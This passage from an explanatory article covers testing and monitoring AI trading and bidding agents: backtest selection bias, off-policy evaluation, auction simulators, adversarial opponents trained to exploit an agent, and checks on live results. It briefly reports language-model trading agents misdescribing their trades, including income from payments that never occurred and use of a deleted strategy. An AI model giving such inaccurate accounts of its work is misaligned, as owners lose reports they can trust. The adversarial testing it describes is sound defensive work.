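But the program checks only whether the bid follows from the model's own figures. A model that doesn't adjust for what winning reveals can calculate every profit from the same inflated value and then choose a bid consistent with those profits, so the program would flag nothing. The first two tests are still needed to catch that error. The study also didn't test larger models, which may make fewer of these mistakes.

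### Choosing a strategy on past data

A backtest runs a trading strategy on past prices to see what it would have earned. Investors often summarise the result with the Sharpe ratio, which is the strategy's average return minus that of a safe investment, divided by the standard deviation of returns. For a yearly Sharpe ratio near zero, the standard error is about 1/√y for y years of data, or about 0.5 for four years.

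Suppose a company tests 100 unrelated, worthless strategies on those four years. The highest of 100 normal errors averages 2.51 standard errors, so the best strategy will show a Sharpe ratio of about 2.51 × 0.5 = 1.25. That result would look convincing if the company had tested only one strategy, because a worthless strategy would do as well less than 1% of the time.

Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, correct for this kind of selection. Their method first calculates the Sharpe ratio that the best of N worthless strategies would show on average:

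SR₀ ≈ s × [0.423 × Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + 0.577 × Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(eN))]

Here s is the standard deviation of the Sharpe ratios across the strategies, e is about 2.718, and Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on the standard normal curve with a share p of the area to its left. For 100 strategies and s = 0.5, the approximation gives 1.27, close to the exact figure. The deflated Sharpe ratio is then

Φ[(SR − SR₀) × √(T − 1) / √(1 − g₃SR + (g₄ − 1)SR²/4)]

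where T is the number of returns and SR is the chosen strategy's Sharpe ratio. Both Sharpe ratios must be for a single period, so with daily returns the yearly figures have to be divided by about 15.9, the square root of the 252 trading days in a year. The result is the chance that a strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of SR₀ would have done worse than the chosen one did.

The remaining terms adjust for returns that don't follow a bell curve. Skewness, g₃, is negative when a strategy has many small gains and a few large losses, as a dealer's strategy can. Kurtosis, g₄, measures how common extreme returns are. Negative skewness and high kurtosis both make an estimated Sharpe ratio less reliable.

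The next table shows why the company has to count every variant. It uses four years of normally distributed daily returns and a chosen strategy with a yearly Sharpe ratio of 1.8.

| Variants tried | Best Sharpe ratio expected from luck | Deflated Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Over 99.9% |
| 10 | 0.77 | 98% |
| 100 | 1.25 | 86% |
| 1,000 | 1.62 | 64% |

If an analyst tries 100 variants but reports only the ten best, the strategy appears to pass a 95% test that it really fails. The count of trials has to include variants that colleagues abandoned and those that a program generated and discarded. The easiest way to keep this count is to have the backtesting software record every run. A hundred near-copies of one strategy are closer to one trial than to 100, so analysts group similar variants before counting.

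A longer backtest makes a lucky result less likely. In *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014) calculate how long a backtest should be for a given number of variants tested. If 100 independent variants have no real edge, the best of them will still show a yearly Sharpe ratio of 1 or more on average, unless the backtest covers more than about 6.4 years. With five years of data, 45 such variants are enough for the best to average 1.

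The deflated Sharpe ratio corrects for the number of strategies tried, but not for mistakes in the backtest. For example, a backtest might assume that the agent could have bought at every price it quoted. In a real market, counterparties would mostly accept the quotes that suited them, so the strategy would earn less than the backtest showed, even if the company had tried only one variant.

### Estimating a policy's value from logs

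A bidding policy needs a different kind of backtest, because the log contains only the results of the old policy's bids, and the new policy would often bid differently. If the old policy chose its bids partly at random, with known probabilities, the company can use inverse probability weighting, which keeps only the records where the old bid matches the new policy's bid and gives more weight to bids the old policy was less likely to make.

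Suppose the laptop refurbisher's old agent bid $9,000 with 80% probability and $9,500 with 20% probability, and the new policy bids $9,500 for some lots and $9,000 for others. Each matching record counts 1/0.2 = 5 times if the bid was $9,500 and 1/0.8 = 1.25 times if it was $9,000. Dividing the weighted total profit by the number of auctions in the log gives an unbiased estimate of the new policy's profit per auction.

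Sample splitting is necessary here too, with one part of the log for designing the policy and another for evaluating it.

Weighting discards most of the records, so its estimates can be very noisy. Many analysts instead fit a model that predicts the outcome of any action, and use it to fill in what the log doesn't show. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* examined 55 papers in *Management Science* that reported gains from data-driven policies. All but two relied on such a model, and 35 used the same model that had chosen the policy.

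### A promised gain that doesn't exist

The paper's straight-line example shows how this can go wrong even with unlimited data. Suppose the refurbisher's agent spent a random amount each day, with every amount from $0 to $10,000 equally likely. Profit rises steadily with spending to $1,000 at $9,900, then falls steeply to zero at $10,000 because the company has no money left for repairs.

An analyst fits a line that starts at zero, so that predicted profit is a constant times spending. Let t be spending as a share of $10,000, and t₀ = 0.99 the share at which profit peaks. The best-fitting line predicts a profit of

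$1,000 × (1 + t₀)/2 × t = $995 × t

The line keeps rising, so spending the full $10,000 every day looks like the best policy. Its predicted profit is $995, but its actual profit is zero.

The usual checks would not reveal the problem:

- The old policy chose its spending at random, so no hidden reason for high spending distorts the log.
- The line explains 96% of the variation in profit, and its typical error is only $58.
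- The predictions look well calibrated. For the tenth of days with the highest spending, the average prediction is $945 and the average profit is $909.
- Sample splitting changes nothing. A line fitted to the other half of the log is the same, because the error comes from using a straight line and not from chance.

The policy moves all spending to the one small region where the line is badly wrong. Weighting would reveal this, since profit averages only about $50 on days when the agent spent within $10 of the limit. But only one day in a thousand is like that, so the log has to be long to include enough of them.

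A more flexible model may not solve the problem. Analysts usually regularise such models with a penalty that keeps them from fitting noise, and the paper shows that this penalty can also create a false gain. Suppose the refurbisher has sent nearly all its lots to workshop B and very few to workshop A. At either workshop, a lot earns $1,000 more for each standard deviation increase in quality.

In the data, an effect of quality in general is almost indistinguishable from an effect of quality at workshop B, so the penalty makes the model attribute half of the effect to each. Its predictions for B are right because the two halves add up, but for A it predicts only half the true effect. It therefore recommends sending below-average lots to A, where their poor quality seems to matter less, and predicts a gain of about $200 per lot when the true gain is zero. A model trained on fresh data would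 make nearly the same mistake.

The paper also simulated a programme that assigns refugees to cities, in which no assignment could raise the overall employment rate. Evaluating assignments with a model still produced estimated gains of around 60%. Earlier studies of real programmes used similar methods and reported gains of 22% to 75%.

In *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices*, Bansak, Paulson and colleagues (2026) re-examined one of those programmes, which several of them had helped to design. In the original data, 33.7% of refugees found work. The model predicted a gain of 13.2 percentage points, and three weighting methods gave estimates of 9.6 to 14.2 points. They conclude that their original result was not an artefact of selection, and suggest that their models may even have understated the gain by pulling extreme predictions towards the average.

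The agreement is reassuring, but two of the three 95% intervals include zero. In a newer data set, simple weighting gave a gain of 4.3 points, with an interval from −7.0 to 15.7, while the model predicted 8.4. The evidence suggests that the gain is real but doesn't establish its size. This is consistent with the simulation, which showed that the method can report a large gain where there is none, but not that every gain it reports is false.

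Two of the methods correct a model's prediction by the weighted average of its errors on the matching records. If the probabilities are known and the model is fitted on separate data, a bad model makes the estimate noisier but doesn't bias it. This approach is usually the best choice for the fourth test, but it requires a log with random variation. Without one, the company needs a small live trial with randomised bids.

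### Looking for a gain that can be confirmed

An unbiased evaluation may reject a good policy because the estimate is too noisy. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2025) address this in *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* by considering the evaluation when they design the policy. Their method looks for policies that balance the expected gain against the expected z-score, the gain divided by its standard error.

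A policy very different from the old one matches few records, so the estimate of its performance has a large standard error. The method therefore keeps some randomness and starts from the old policy's probabilities. When the only options are one treatment or no treatment, it changes each person's probability of treatment in proportion to the estimated gain divided by the variance of that estimate. The probability changes a lot when the benefit is clear and very little when it is doubtful.

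One test of the new method used data from an experiment in which about 680,000 pharmacy customers received one of 22 text messages about flu vaccination, or none. A model chose the message with the best predicted result for each person, and its predictions implied a 20% increase in the vaccination rate. A weighted estimate from separate data put the increase at 3.5%, which was not statistically significant. The new method found a policy with a similar increase that was significant at the 95% level, and another with half that increase that was significant at the 99% level.

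The method made the gain easier to confirm without making it larger. Its predictions were also far too optimistic, so it still needed the separate evaluation. Bastani and colleagues seem to have picked these two policies after seeing test results for the whole range, which would somewhat overstate their significance. A company should choose one policy before it looks at the test data.

### What auction simulators leave out

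Logs can't show how rivals would respond to a new policy. Simulators can, if their rivals behave realistically. Three public ones for advertising differ in what they include:

- AuctionGym lets researchers compare ways of learning to bid. According to Su, Huo and colleagues (2024), in *AuctionNet*, it treats each auction as a separate decision, so it can't test whether an agent spends its budget too early. They also say that it ignores the influence of other agents, whereas *AdCraft* (2023) describes it as a competitive setting with many agents.
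- AdCraft simulates campaigns on search engines. Its rivals' behaviour comes from fixed probability distributions, so they don't compete as real bidders do.
- AuctionNet imitates Alibaba's advertising platform. In it, 48 bidding agents with limited budgets compete for about 500,000 advertising opportunities per simulated period.

AuctionNet is the most realistic of the three, but it assumes that each agent's estimates of value are accurate. This removes the errors that cause the optimizer's curse and the winner's curse, so an agent with no defence against either can score well. A tester can add random errors to the estimates the agent receives and score it on the true values. If some of the value is common to all bidders, the tester also needs to add separate errors to the rivals' estimates.

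The benchmark's published comparison has a selection effect of its own. When several agents used the same algorithm, Su and colleagues reported the best one, which favours algorithms with more agents or more variable results.

Simulated rivals may also be too predictable. *AIGB-R1* (2026) trains a bidding agent in a version of AuctionNet against opponents that were pretrained on the same data set. Its designers checked the simulator by replaying recorded campaigns and comparing the results at each step. This tests how well it reproduces known bids, but not how real rivals would respond to new ones.

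Competition can matter even when nobody is bidding. In *Evaluation of Agents under Simulated AI Marketplace Dynamics* (Kim, Salemi and colleagues, 2026), simulated users chose between AI systems that answer factual questions. DeepSeek V3.2 and Llama 3.3 had almost identical benchmark scores, but in one run DeepSeek attracted 21.0% of the questions and Llama 14.4%. With only ten users, much of that difference could be chance, so a company should repeat any simulated market many times before relying on a ranking.

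### Training an opponent against the agent

The rivals in these simulators pursue their own goals and don't search for the agent's weaknesses. In the fifth test, the company trains an opponent whose only reward is the money it makes from the agent.

The agent's code, model and instructions stay frozen during the test so that the opponent has a fixed target. But if the agent will learn from its trades after launch, it should also learn during the test. Otherwise the test could miss exploits like that of the seller who gave items away and later charged too much, which worked only because the buyer relied on its own past profits.

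The refurbisher's test opponent could choose which laptops to offer, how many, at what price and with what description, and could resubmit anything the agent refused. The company would run the test under two conditions. In the first, the opponent would see only whether the agent accepts, as a real seller would. In the second, it would also see the agent's estimates. The difference in results would show how much the agent's safety depends on keeping those estimates secret.

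The tester should report how much more profit the opponent had made than an honest seller would have after 10, 100 and 1,000 offers. The company can then compare these figures with how quickly it would notice a loss. A weakness that costs $400 a week and takes five offers to find may be more urgent than one that costs $1,600 a week and takes 10,000.

Choosing the most successful opponent creates an optimizer's curse in the test itself. If 50 opponents are equally good, and the tester measures each one's profit with a standard error of $200, the highest measured profit will be about $450 too high on average. The tester should test that opponent again in new trades and report the profit from the second test.

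Even an accurate figure is only a minimum, because a better opponent might extract more. Different kinds of opponent find different weaknesses. A program can search prices quickly, while a language model or a person can try persuasion, as the customers of Anthropic's shop did. After each repair, the company should train new opponents from scratch, because the old ones haven't learned to get around the change.

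## Checking a deployed agent's results

Tests before launch can only approximate how real sellers, rivals and customers will respond to an agent. Live trades show how they actually respond, but a company can trace a loss to its cause only if it recorded the relevant facts when the agent made each decision.

### What to record

The laptop refurbisher could keep a record like this for each purchase:

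| What to record | Example |
|---|---|
| Every option considered, with its estimate and standard error | 12 lots, with the chosen one estimated at $11,500 and a standard error of $1,000 |
| The bid or quote, including any random part | $10,000, of which $100 was random |
| Number of rivals | 7 |
| The counterparty and its earlier deals with the agent | Seller 218, 14 earlier deals |
| Outside auctions, how quickly the counterparty accepted | Not applicable |
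| Version of the model, instructions and settings | Version 31 |
| Outcome, added later | Resold after 30 days for $10,300 |
| General price level at purchase and resale | Used-laptop index at 100, then 98 |

The agent also needs a record of the lots it lost and the offers sellers refused, even though it may never learn what those lots were worth.

The options an agent considered are all those its software displayed to the model. Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, followed two fleets of language-model agents that traded cryptocurrencies for their users. In one fleet, the software showed each agent a list of the three assets that had risen most. The agents picked the third-ranked asset 1.75 times as often as the fourth, which was not on the list.

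Facts about an agent's trades should come from the exchange or the company's own accounts, because the agent's description of them can be wrong. Some of the agents reported income from a type of payment that their simulated accounts never made. One opened 31 of its 32 positions under a strategy that its owner had already deleted, so the record should include the strategy's version number. In one test, 14.9% of the agents' tool calls failed even though the software reported that the messages had gone through.

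### Why average profit is not enough

Suppose the refurbisher's agent expects to make $1,500 per lot but makes only $500. The $1,000 shortfall could occur because the agent chose overestimated lots from long lists, because sellers kept their better lots, or because laptop prices fell before resale. A rising market can also hide any of the four faults by making the agent profitable despite them.

Short trading contests are especially hard to interpret. In Alpha Arena, a 2025 contest, six language models each traded cryptocurrencies with $10,000, and two had more than doubled their money partway through. In *Zero alpha*, the blogger magnusross (2025) simulated random trading with similar borrowing, which matched the leader's profit about 10% of the time. By the end of the contest, four of the six models had lost money.

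*LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026) recommends reporting an agent's alpha, the part of its return that its exposure to the market doesn't explain. No agent in the paper's benchmark had a statistically significant alpha, and a simple trend-following rule made more than any of them. Even a year of trading by one copy of each model wasn't enough to tell most of the models apart.

Checking the estimates over all items can also mislead, because the estimates for the items the agent wins tend to be too high even if the estimates for all items are right on average. *Calibration Matters* (Fan, Si and Zhang, 2022) found that, on real advertising data, uncorrected predictions for the selected items were consistently more than 3% too high.

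### The main check

A company should therefore calculate the mean disappointment on completed trades, using the estimate that the agent relied on after any corrections. For the lot in the record, the disappointment is $11,500 − $10,300 = $1,200. If the agent's corrections work, the average over many trades should be close to zero. A pessimistic score is deliberately too low, so it should produce a negative average.

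Prediction markets are convenient for this check because everyone learns the outcome. Gu, Kagan and colleagues (2026), in *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?*, released forecasts by 18 language models together with market prices and results. They also simulated several betting strategies. One buys 2(p − q) contracts when the model's probability is p and the price is q, and bets against the event if that number is negative.

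Let y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Under the model's forecast, the expected profit is 2(p − q)². The actual profit is 2(p − q)(y − q), so the disappointment is 2(p − q)(p − y). Gu and colleagues split each model's return into one part for accuracy and one for distance from the market price. The second part is (p − q)², half the expected profit, so doubling it gives the return that the model's forecasts implied.

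| Model | Return implied by its forecasts | Simulated return | Disappointment, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, prompt B | 54.4% | 38.9% | 15.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 33.4% | 29.0% | 4.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 31.8% | 26.7% | 5.1 |
| GPT-5.5, prompt B | 64.4% | 16.8% | 47.6 |
| GPT-5.5, prompt C | 45.8% | 7.3% | 38.5 |

All five made money, but GPT-5.5 with prompt B made only about a quarter of the profit its forecasts implied. Every simulated bet went through at the recorded price, so no counterparty could pick which bets to accept. The shortfall must have come from something else, such as overconfident forecasts or choosing bets where the model disagreed with the market.

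For the first three models in the table, betting only on the largest gaps between forecast and price earned 22 to 30 percentage points less than the strategy above.

Low disappointment doesn't prove that an agent chooses well. An agent that estimates every lot at the average value and picks at random would have no disappointment on average, but it would miss the better lots. Measuring this loss, called regret, requires information about the lots the agent passed up.

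### Separating the causes

If the mean disappointment is clearly above zero, a regression can show which circumstances make it worse. One version is

d = a + b₁σg(n) + b₂σg(r + 1) + b₃f + b₄ ln(1 + h) + c + error

- d is the disappointment on one trade, and σ is the standard error of the estimate.
- g(n) is the average of the highest of n standard normal errors, from the earlier table. It is 1.54 for ten options and 0 for one.
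- n is the number of options, and r is the number of rivals.
- f is 1 if the counterparty accepted unusually fast, and 0 otherwise.
- h is the number of earlier deals with the same counterparty.
- c is a separate amount for each counterparty.
- a is the part that none of these explains.

If the corrections work, b₁ and b₂ should be near zero. With uncorrected estimates, b₁ would be about 1 if the agent always chose among equally good options. When the agent both picks from a list and bids against rivals, the effects of the optimizer's curse and adverse selection don't simply add up, so the coefficients help identify the cause but don't measure it exactly.

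| Disappointment rises with | Likely cause | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Number of options, or standard error | Optimizer's curse | Noisy estimates also worsen the other faults |
| Number of rivals | Winner's curse | Sellers may invite more bidders for poor items |
| Particular counterparties, or fast acceptances | Adverse selection | Bad luck, or sellers that use software to reply |
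| Repeated dealings with one counterparty | Learned exploitation | A market that fell over the same period |
| None of these | Bias in all estimates, or a market-wide price move | An optimizer's curse that doesn't depend on the length of the list |

The last row matters for agents that buy everything above a minimum standard. A longer list leads such an agent to buy more items but doesn't increase the average overestimate per item. Fan and colleagues analyzed systems that select a fixed share of items and found that the error depends mainly on how much the predictions vary, not on how many items are selected. The optimizer's curse can therefore be present even if overestimation doesn't change with list length.

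The worst of many counterparties also looks bad partly by luck. If the agent has bought 20 lots from each of 50 equally honest sellers, and outcomes have a standard deviation of 20% of the estimate, the seller with the worst results will look about 10 percentage points worse than the average. The company should therefore identify suspicious sellers in one period and judge them on their trades in the next.

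Groups' results can also differ because the groups traded on different days. After checking which days each group of agents had traded, Barton and colleagues withdrew two claims that a particular group was profitable. To test whether a seller has learned to exploit the agent, the refurbisher should compare that seller's later deals with other sellers' deals in the same weeks.

Some losses are not caused by the agent's estimates. In one of the fleets that Barton and colleagues studied, 43% of positions rose by at least 3% within a day, yet the agents closed almost half of those at a loss. The company should also check that each bid matches the agent's calculations, since *Budget, Readout or Reasoning?* found models that calculated the best bid and then submitted a different one.

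### Markouts

An agent that quotes share prices can look for adverse selection within seconds by using markouts. Suppose it bids $104 and asks $106, so the midpoint is $105, and someone buys 100 shares from it at $106. Ten seconds later the midpoint is $106.50. The price has risen by $1.50 since the agent sold, so

markout = −($106.50 − $105) = −$1.50 per share

The agent also gained $1 a share by selling above the midpoint, but it still lost $0.50 a share overall, or $50 on the trade.

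Definitions of markout vary, so the company has to check which one its software uses. *Multi-Level Market Making with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures markout from the trade price instead of the midpoint, which would give −$0.50 here. Zhai (2026), in *Public Trader Identity*, measures it from the perspective of the trader who accepted the quote, which would give +$1.50 for the same trade.

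The time horizon should be long enough for the counterparty's information to reach the price, but no longer. Random price movements grow roughly with the square root of time, so a 1,000-second horizon has about ten times the noise of a ten-second one and needs about 100 times as many trades for the same precision.

Zhai measured this on Hyperliquid, a cryptocurrency exchange that publishes the account behind every order. When traders dealt with the tenth of accounts that were most costly to trade against, the price moved against them by 1.25 basis points (hundredths of a percent) after half a second and 2.11 after ten seconds. The move was still elevated after five minutes. The average gap between bid and ask in these markets was 0.2 to 0.6 basis points, too little to cover these losses.

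The time horizon can change the result of a comparison. In *Fragmentation, Price Formation, and Cross-Impact in Bitcoin Markets* (2021), a simple strategy had worse price moves after its trades than a more sophisticated one over most horizons, but looked better at half a second. A company should choose its main horizon in advance and also report results for several others. *Multi-Level Market Making with Reinforcement Learning* uses a 30-second horizon because its agents make decisions about that often.

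Comparing filled quotes with unfilled ones also helps, because the market price is visible whether or not anyone trades. If prices move against the agent after its quotes fill but not after similar quotes expire, counterparties are picking the trades that are bad for the agent. *The Market Maker's Dilemma* (2025) found a related trade-off in live trading. Orders in the shorter queue are more likely to fill, but often do so just before the price moves against them.

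Markouts are most useful when the company can group them by counterparty. Zhai ranked 2,314 accounts over ten days and compared the ranking with the next ten days. The rank correlation was 0.52, so an account's earlier results were a fair predictor of its later ones. Almost all the extra cost came from the worst quarter of accounts, and it was highest in the worst twentieth. However, one person can use several accounts, and many exchanges don't reveal the counterparty.

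### Small random changes to bids

An agent usually bids more for lots it values more, so its ordinary records can't show whether a higher bid brings in better lots or the agent bids more when it has overestimated. Adding a small random amount to each bid solves this problem, because the random amount is unrelated to anything about the lot.

Suppose the refurbisher makes 1,000 offers of $9,800 and 1,000 of $10,200, chosen at random among lots with the same estimate.

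| Offer | Offers accepted | Average value of lots bought | Total profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $9,800 | 400 | $9,900 | $40,000 |
| $10,200 | 500 | $10,000 | −$100,000 |

The higher offer brought in 100 extra lots, and the totals imply that their value averaged $10,400. Owners who accept only the higher offer have better lots, which is a sign of adverse selection. If the optimizer's curse were the only problem, owners' decisions to sell would be unrelated to the value of their lots, and the average value of the lots bought would be the same at both prices.

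The experiment also shows why the higher price reduces profit. The agent makes $200 on each of the 100 extra lots, or $20,000 in total, but pays $400 more for each of the 400 lots it could have bought at the lower price, which costs $160,000.

In a common-value auction, a bid raised at random also wins better items, because it beats rivals with higher estimates. The test can therefore distinguish the optimizer's curse from selection by other people, but not the winner's curse from adverse selection. The company can also randomly vary how many options the agent sees. If disappointment is smaller when the agent sees fewer options, the optimizer's curse is the likely cause.

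Small changes to the best bid reduce expected profit only slightly. Suppose an item is worth $100 to the agent and the highest rival bid is equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $100. The best bid is $50, with an expected profit of $25. Raising or lowering the bid by $5 reduces that profit by 1%, and changing it by $10 reduces it by 4%. The larger change loses four times as much per auction but needs only about a quarter as many auctions, so the total loss is similar and the test ends sooner.

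The agent should draw one random amount per item and reuse it for every offer on that item. Otherwise, sellers will resubmit the item until they get a high offer. Measuring the value of the items takes a lot of data. If values have a standard deviation of $2,000, detecting the $100 difference in the table would take about 6,300 purchases at each price. Measuring how a bid affects the chance of winning takes much less data.

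### How many trades it takes

Suppose the company wants to detect an average overestimate of 2% when individual outcomes vary by 20%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is no overestimate, and wants an 80% chance of detecting one of 2%. These choices correspond to 1.96 and 0.84 standard errors, so the number of completed trades it needs is

n = [(1.96 + 0.84) × 20/2]² = 28² = 784

| Variation in outcomes | To detect 1% | To detect 2% | To detect 5% |
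|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 784 | 196 | 32 |
| 20% | 3,136 | 784 | 126 |
| 100% | 78,400 | 19,600 | 3,136 |

At 250 lots a year, the refurbisher would need more than three years to collect 784 trades. After one year, it could reliably detect only overestimates of about 3.5% or more. Finding the cause would take even longer, because detecting a 2-point difference between two equal groups, such as auctions with few and many rivals, requires 1,568 trades in each group.

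The bottom row applies to prediction-market contracts that cost 50 cents, which either double the stake or lose it. In a live trial by Gu and colleagues, a Gemini 3 agent traded in 129 Kalshi markets over 26 days and turned $200 into $360.67. Even if its bets were independent and the contracts all cost about 50 cents, the trial could reliably detect a disappointment only if it was at least about 25% of the stake. The return was 80%, or 24% without the three best and three worst trades.

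The formula assumes independent outcomes. Barton and colleagues found that treating each trade as independent made their margins of error about 2.5 times too narrow, because trades on the same day are affected by the same market conditions. If the same were true of the refurbisher, it would need about 4,900 trades instead of 784. The simplest solution is to treat each day's average disappointment as one observation.

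The same problem affects *Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which gave six language models $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi. All six lost between 16% and 31% over 57 days. The trial recorded 700 settled positions, but at least 71% of each model's positions were bets on the weather, and one account lost 9% in an afternoon when several related bets settled together. Zhang and colleagues left comparing the models' probabilities with market prices to future work, so the losses don't show how much the models overestimated the value of their bets.

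Subtracting market-wide price changes removes some of the variation that trades share. In the example record, the laptop index fell by 2%, which accounts for $230 of the $1,200 disappointment. If such changes account for half the variance, the company needs 392 trades instead of 784. It should still report the unadjusted figure, because an agent that buys more whenever its price forecast is too high is partly responsible for the loss that the adjustment removes. Zhai makes a similar adjustment by comparing each trade with other accounts' trades in the same asset and minute.

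Good lots often resell first, so early results can look too favourable. Suppose the agent buys 100 lots in a month. The 60 that sell quickly bring in $100 more than estimated each, and the 40 still unsold will each bring in $600 less. The average result is $100 above the estimate for the early sales, but $180 below it once all the lots have sold. The company should group trades by purchase date and wait until nearly all of a group has sold before judging the results, or value unsold lots at a price someone would pay today.

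Each extra look at the data adds another chance of a false alarm. If a company tests at the 5% level after each tenth of its planned trades, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19%. Using a threshold of about 1% at each of the ten looks keeps the overall chance at 5%. Barton and colleagues recalculated one result's p-value, the probability of a result at least that extreme by chance, as data arrived. It went from 0.0067 to 0.19 and then to 0.0277.

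A company can measure the remaining noise in an agent's results by running two identical copies of the agent. When Barton and colleagues ran two copies with identical instructions, the copies' profits differed by about $3,500. A smaller difference between two versions of an agent would be weak evidence that one is better.

Acceptance rates give an earlier warning than resale prices because the refurbisher learns immediately whether an owner accepts its offer. If it plans for owners to accept 40% of its offers, about 190 offers are enough to detect a true rate of 50%. As with Zillow's houses, a rate well above plan suggests that the offers are too high.

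### What to do after each finding

- **Optimizer's curse: shrink more.** The company needs a better figure for the standard error. Fan and colleagues suggest retraining the model several times on resampled data or with different random starting points, and measuring how much its predictions for the same items change. This should cover all the items on offer, not just past purchases. It won't reveal an error that every version of the model shares.
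- **Winner's curse: shade more.** The extra shading should depend on the number of rivals and the standard error. Subtracting the average disappointment from every bid would be too much in small auctions and too little in large ones.
- **Adverse selection: widen prices, trade smaller amounts or inspect.** The company should judge a counterparty by the markout and the spread together. If trades with it have a markout of −$0.80 and the agent earns $1 from the spread, they are still profitable. *Optimal Quoting under Adverse Selection and Price Reading* (2025) similarly concludes that a market maker shouldn't necessarily avoid a group of clients that selects against it.
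- **Learned exploitation: limit the counterparty and fix the error.** The limit only reduces the loss until someone finds out what the agent overvalues.
- **Cause unknown and losses large: stop.** The company should set a maximum loss before launch, and stop when the agent reaches it, whether or not the result is statistically significant.

Every correction changes which trades the agent gets, so the company has to measure the disappointment again after each one. *On Calibrated Predictions for Auction Selection Mechanisms* (McMahan and Muralidharan, 2012) shows that under some auction rules, no adjustment makes the predictions accurate for the items that win. The takeover problem is similar, because each cut in the offer also lowers the average value of the companies the buyer gets. If disappointment stays at the same percentage after each cut, adverse selection is a likely cause, and another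 cut won't fix it.

Corrections work better in code than in instructions to a language model. Barton and colleagues studied agents that traded with borrowed money and could lose a position if the price moved too far. Some agents stated how far away that point was before they traded. They took positions of the same size as the other agents did, but lost 5.8% of them, compared with 1.2% for the others. The researchers calculated that automatically closing every position after a 2% loss or a 4% gain would have improved the average result per position by 0.39%, though the agents would still have lost money.

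After stopping the agent, the company can let it choose trades without carrying them out, but this test will make the agent look better than it is. Zhang and colleagues point out that simulated trades always go through, while real ones need someone willing to take the other side. The company should therefore restart the agent with small real trades and compare them with the old agent's trades over the same days.
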